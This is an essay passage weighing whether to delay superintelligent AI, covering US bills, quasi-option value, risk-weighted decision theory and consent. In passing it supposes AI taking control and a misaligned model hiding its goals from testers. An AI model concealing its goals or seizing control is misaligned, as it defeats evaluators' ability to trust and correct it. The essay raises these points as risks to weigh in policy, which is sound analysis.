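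Some critics doubt that Anthropic would stop even if it should. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers complained that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also cited its decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. The actualist raises the same doubt about Professor Procrastinate, and dropping the promises is evidence for the critics' view. But VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. A company at the front can evidently delay for that long, but most of the proposed routes require a much longer delay.

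Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most powerful AI, but none was law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says that all three, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes lawmakers as very slow to act.

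Congress works slowly, and less than three months have passed since Amodei's first appeal, so the lack of a law is weak evidence that a slowdown is impossible. Any of the three bills could make American companies take more care, but none could bind China. The main step the American and Chinese governments have taken together is a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Plan A would require them to go much further and let inspectors into each other's data centres. Until someone seriously tries to negotiate those inspections, both the people who call a ten-year slowdown impossible and the people who count on one are guessing.

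## Should expected value decide the matter at all?

If governments agreed on a slower route because it had a higher expected value, they would still be multiplying guessed probabilities by guessed values. Some people think nobody should settle humanity's fate that way, but most of their objections are better arguments against a careless route than against comparing routes.

### Keeping the choice open

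People who decide not to launch superintelligence this year can still launch it next year. If they launch it and it kills everyone, nobody gets to choose again. A comparison between launching it and never launching it misses this difference because it leaves out the option of waiting.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the same problem with wild land. You can't restore an ancient forest after clearing it, but if you keep it, you can clear it later, once you know more about its value. In an example from OECD's *Quasi-option value*, keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something precious, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If both cases are equally likely, promising to keep it forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to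 find out is worth 230, because you then keep the forest only if it is precious. Economists call the extra value of being able to wait and learn the quasi-option value.

As before, let extinction be worth 0, an ordinary future 1 and utopia 10. Suppose a new AI system has a 20% chance of causing extinction and will otherwise bring utopia.

| Choice | Expected value | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
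|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | |
| Wait for a perfect test, and launch only if the system passes | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 | 2.4% |
| Wait until researchers can also repair a deadly system | 10 | 20% |

The test alone is worth little. If it shows that the system is deadly, people go back to an ordinary future, which is worth only a tenth as much as utopia. If utopia were worth 1,000 times as much as an ordinary future, the test would justify a loss of only 0.025%, but the repair would still justify 20%. People with very high hopes for AI should therefore care most about whether a delay gives researchers time to fix the problems they find.

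A real test would also fail some safe systems. If it failed 5% of them, a system that failed would still have a one-in-six chance of being safe. On these values that chance is worth 1.67, so the planner should launch whatever the result, which makes the test useless. Almost everyone would refuse to launch a system with a five-in-six chance of killing everybody, so either they don't accept these values or they don't want expected value to decide.

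An irreversible act can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that developing the land at once is best if the immediate benefits are large enough. They claim that people who ignore the chance to learn will undervalue waiting. Delay can have irreversible effects too. The OECD chapter notes that governments that wait for better climate science let warming continue in the meantime. Similarly, nobody can bring back the people who die while the world waits for safer AI.

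Fisher and Hanemann also describe an exception. The case for some building gets stronger when only building can teach you what you need to know, just as an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil. Joshua Gans makes a similar argument about AI in a study summarised in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. Some harms, such as job losses, are hard to assess until people use AI in real markets, so he thinks it makes little sense to slow down because of them if the rollout can be reversed. Extinction can't be reversed, but developers could study a stronger system in a sealed laboratory before launching it, much as an oil company can drill a small exploratory well before developing a whole field.

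In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that when society learns about a technology's dangers over time, it should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

All of this requires people to learn something while they wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two countries racing to build AI, assumes that they do, while Gan works out how much they would need to learn. In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Alternatively, a laboratory could first put all its computing power into safety, then follow the development path it would otherwise have taken. Because computing power keeps growing, after a year's wait the laboratory could follow that path with an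 eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving much more for safety.

If safety research is about 70% as productive as the scenario assumes, this plan cuts the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the research is less than 57% as productive, no plan can both keep the danger below roughly 1% a month and finish within a year of the original date. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to compare launching now with launching later, but it doesn't show that launching later is better unless the research works.

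### Caring more about the worst cases

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or gamble on one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has a higher expected value, 50 species, but it seems reasonable to take the 49.

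The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that allows this. You start with the worst possible outcome and add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected value, the weight is the probability p of doing at least that well. In Buchak's theory it is r(p), and people who care more about bad cases have an r(p) lower than p. Pettigrew uses r(p) = p^k, where a higher k means more aversion to risk. With the same values as before,

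risk-weighted value = r(chance of survival) × 1 + r(chance of utopia) × 9.

These are the results for the two routes in the earlier example, where the fast route had a 10% risk of extinction and the careful route 2%:

| k | Certain birds Sheila would swap for the gamble | No advanced AI | Fast route | Careful route | Largest loss from delay worth accepting for the careful route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
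| 1 (expected value) | 50 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.92 | 8.2% |
| 1.5 | 35 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.65 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 1.62 | 1.92 | 15.7% |
| 2.585 | 17 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.45 | 19.8% |

According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022), the bottom row is close to the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. Someone that cautious would accept a loss from delay more than twice as large as someone who goes by expected value would. Leaving aside the delay, even someone who likes taking risks should prefer the careful route, because it offers a better chance of both survival and utopia.

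Risk aversion does less to favor the careful route if safety lowers the chance of utopia. In the bottom row, the careful route with only a 20% chance of utopia is still slightly worse than the fast route, at 1.09 against 1.16.

Pettigrew's main argument concerns futures worse than extinction. He imagines humanity surviving for a billion years, either in great happiness or in equally great misery. He puts the chance of the happy future at one in 100,000 and the chance of the miserable one at one in ten million. In an expected-value calculation, the happy future counts for 100 times as much. But with k = 1.5, its weight falls to about one in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises to about one in seven million. A moderately cautious person who wants to do the most good should then donate to an imaginary charity that works for a painless end to humanity, rather than to one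 that tries to prevent extinction.

He doesn't recommend doing this. He expects many readers to conclude that one of the assumptions must be wrong, and says he doesn't know what to conclude himself. His result depends heavily on the happy future being so unlikely. With the same attitude to risk and a 30% chance of utopia, you would prefer extinction only if you put the chance of an equally extreme miserable future above about 11%.

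Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that people who fear a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, because whatever your attitude to risk, it is better to replace a chance of misery with a chance of a good future than with a chance of extinction. They also doubt that anyone could arrange a painless end. The realistic methods, which include war, engineered diseases and reckless AI development, could make a miserable future more likely. AI, for example, might take control without killing everyone. So even someone who accepts Pettigrew's calculations has no reason to favour careless AI development.

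They add that Buchak's theory can make waiting look worse than it should. Suppose Earth and another planet have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming miserable. Someone with k = 2 would rather both planets were empty than take that gamble. If humanity waits before ending itself, it has an even chance of gaining the technology to spare the other planet the gamble too. Yet immediate extinction scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, because the new middling outcome takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. This oddity doesn't affect the perfect test for AI, where waiting replaces extinction with an ordinary future. With k = 2, the test justifies a delay loss of 5.3%, up from 2.4%.

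### Who may take the risk?

A single launch of advanced AI would affect everybody, and people differ in how much risk they want to take. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together. Their leader can't ask the others before deciding whether to continue up a dangerous slope, and if she falls, they all fall. She knows that five would continue and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak proposes a stricter rule, that if you don't know someone's attitude to risk, you should choose for them as cautiously as is reasonable. On either view, the heads of AI companies shouldn't impose their own taste for risk on everyone else.

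Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more natural explanation is that the leader would be exposing people to serious harm without their consent. A doctor may carry out a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she knows nothing else about his attitude to risk. Mogensen objects to extending Buchak's rule to future people because nobody has found an acceptable way to combine the attitudes of people whose existence depends on the choice. That problem doesn't arise for the eight billion people who are already alive.

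Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks you to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He thinks Altman has more reason for restraint than the driver does, because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk.

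He treats the stakes too quickly, because the benefits of AI are greater as well. If the passengers have 40 years left, a 1% risk of death takes almost five months off each one's life expectancy to save five minutes. On Bostrom's figures, AI could give people more than a thousand extra years, so a 1% risk would be well worth taking if the alternative were no AI. The taxi works better as a comparison between a fast route and a slow one. Passengers who refuse the jump still cross the bridge five minutes later. Similarly, people who refuse a fast route to AI may still get its benefits by a slower one, although some of them will die before those benefits arrive.

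Nobody has asked those people for their consent either. Contractualists think morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect, as Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* explains. An 80-year-old could object to a ten-year delay because it may take away her only chance of a much longer life. A ten-year-old could object to the fast route in the example because it raises his risk of being killed by eight percentage points, and he would very probably live to enjoy the benefits even after the delay. A dying patient can often try an experimental drug without endangering anyone else, but launching superintelligence would also put people at risk who don't want to take the chance.

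Giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, and the ethicist Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less isn't informed consent, because people can't opt out. Häggström therefore wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks voters deserve a say even if AI goes well, because it would still transform their jobs and the rest of society. Such an election would have to let voters choose among different routes, including how long each would take, because a vote on AI as a whole would leave out the choice on which the 80-year-old and the ten-year-old disagree.

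His closest precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead, although the people who made the decision did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire.

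### When the numbers are guesses

The physicists could calculate the danger from known physics, but nobody can do that for an AI takeover. One commenter on Grace's driving post worries that people let expected-value calculations override better intuitions. The commenter thinks people feel uncomfortable writing down very large positive or negative values, so they choose moderate ones and understate irreversible losses.

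The worked example may have this fault. It puts extinction at 0 and an ordinary future at 1, so the drop from an ordinary future to extinction is only a ninth as large as the rise from an ordinary future to utopia. If you decided on reflection that extinction should be −100, the value of the fast route would fall from 3.6 to −6.4, far below that of a world without AI. The careful route would be worth 1.92, still the best of the three.

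Someone replied that building AI now instead of later already has very bad expected value, so the problem is how people calculate it rather than the use of expected value itself. The two commenters disagree less than they seem to, because the first still considers expected value useful and suggests that people prone to middling numbers should consult their intuitions and then look for values that would explain them. But a habit of choosing middling numbers can also exaggerate the danger, since someone who feels silly saying 0.1% may say 5%.

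Another commenter suggested applying expected value to policies instead of single decisions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. A limit on risk therefore has to cover a whole course of AI development, including all the models that companies release along the way.

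Bad estimates distort a comparison of routes less than a choice between building AI and never building it, because some of the errors cancel. If both risks are five times smaller than estimated, the careful route is still safer. But how much delay to accept is much less certain. The largest loss worth accepting from delay falls from 8.2% to 1.6% if both risks are five times smaller, and rises to 16.7% if both are twice as large. With a background risk of 1% a year, the longest wait worth accepting ranges from about a year and a half to 18 years.

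When the numbers are this uncertain, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their current tests can't show this. A misaligned model might hide its goals, so testers can trust the results only if they already know it isn't deceiving them. It is reasonable to require this proof from developers, because they are risking everyone's lives. But people who want a ten-year delay are also asking others to give something up, so they should have to show that safety research would make good use of the time. They can't show that until someone measures how productive the research is.
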